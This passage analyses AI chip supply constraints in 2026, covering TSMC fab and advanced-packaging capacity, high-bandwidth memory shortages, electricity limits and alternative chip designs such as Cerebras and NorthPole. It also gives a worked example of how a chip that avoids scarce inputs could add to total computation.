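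TSMC is expanding as fast as it can, but one of its senior executives said that nearly 20 factories under construction at once still couldn't fully meet demand (UDN, *台積電：AI產能追不上需求 20座晶圓廠同時蓋廠也不夠應付*, 2026). By July, the equipment TSMC needed to meet 2026 demand had risen to 1.9 times its original estimate. For CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates of just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. TSMC has not confirmed the reported 20% price increase. Packaging makes up about 15% of component spending, so the increase would add only 3% to the total. Prices can be a poor guide to scarcity, because a company that can't get packaging can't finish its chips.

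Customers can also use Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T. Intel was preparing to increase production for products due in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

Electricity could become the next limit. In the International Energy Agency forecast cited by Patel and Singh, data centres' total electricity consumption roughly doubles between 2025 and 2030, while consumption by AI-focused centres triples, growing about 25% a year. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year, AI computation could grow only 1.75-fold a year, whereas installed capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Using number formats with fewer bits would narrow this gap, and electricity consumption could exceed the forecast. But unless electricity supply or efficiency grows much faster than these figures suggest, computation will have to grow more slowly.

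### Which chips avoid the shortages

TPUs and Trainium chips need the same three inputs as GPUs, and Epoch AI counts them when it measures demand for each input. Most of the more unusual designs avoid high-bandwidth memory, but many need more silicon instead.

| Type of chip | High-bandwidth memory | Advanced packaging | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU, Trainium | Needs it | Needs it | Same advanced processes as GPUs |
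| Groq, Cerebras | Avoids it | Doesn't need it to attach memory | Much more per model |
| NorthPole | Avoids it | Doesn't need it to attach memory | Older 12-nanometre process, but many chips |
| Loihi 2 | Avoids it | Doesn't need it to attach memory | Intel's own advanced process, many chips |
| Analogue in-memory | Can avoid it | Usually avoids it | Can use older processes |
| Optical | Still needs some memory for weights | Needs it to join optical and electronic parts | Can use older processes for the optical parts |

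Cerebras uses far more silicon to get more memory bandwidth. Each of its chips takes up a whole wafer and has 44 gigabytes of memory. A wafer of the same size yields roughly 60 H100 processors, which have 4,800 gigabytes of separate memory between them. Cerebras therefore needs over 100 times as much advanced silicon to hold the same model, but it gets about 100 times the memory bandwidth per wafer. This trade was more attractive in 2025, when advanced silicon was easier to get than memory, than it would be on a 3-nanometre process in 2026.

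NorthPole avoids that competition because it is made on an older process. But IBM's largest published system used 96 cards for each copy of a model with 8 billion weights, so serving a frontier model would take a very large number of chips. A chip with a model built into its circuits needs no memory for the weights, but it still needs memory for each user's cache.

Whether neuromorphic and analogue chips would ease a shortage of electricity is less certain, given how much energy GPUs save by batching.

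### How an ordinary chip could raise total computation

During a shortage, a chip that avoids the scarcest input can add more computation than one with better price-performance. Suppose buyers can afford 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, but there is only enough high-bandwidth memory for 6 million. A new chip with twice the computation per dollar of a GPU, but the same memory needs per unit of computation, would save buyers money without adding to the total. If another chip had half the computation per dollar of a GPU but needed no high-bandwidth memory, buyers could spend the remaining 40% of their money on it and get another 2 million H100-equivalents, raising the total by a third.

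New computing capacity has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, so that gain equals about four months of growth. This assumes that factories have spare silicon for the new chip and that the chip can do work buyers want. Chips with little memory might serve small models or draft text for a larger model to check, leaving GPUs free for training.

The opportunity may also be short. Given the usual development time, a chip begun at the end of 2026 would arrive in 2028 or 2029, when memory and packaging may be easier to get. Companies that already have a suitable chip are in a much better position. An electricity shortage could last longer because new power plants and grid connections can take years, which would give a more energy-efficient chip more time to reach the market.
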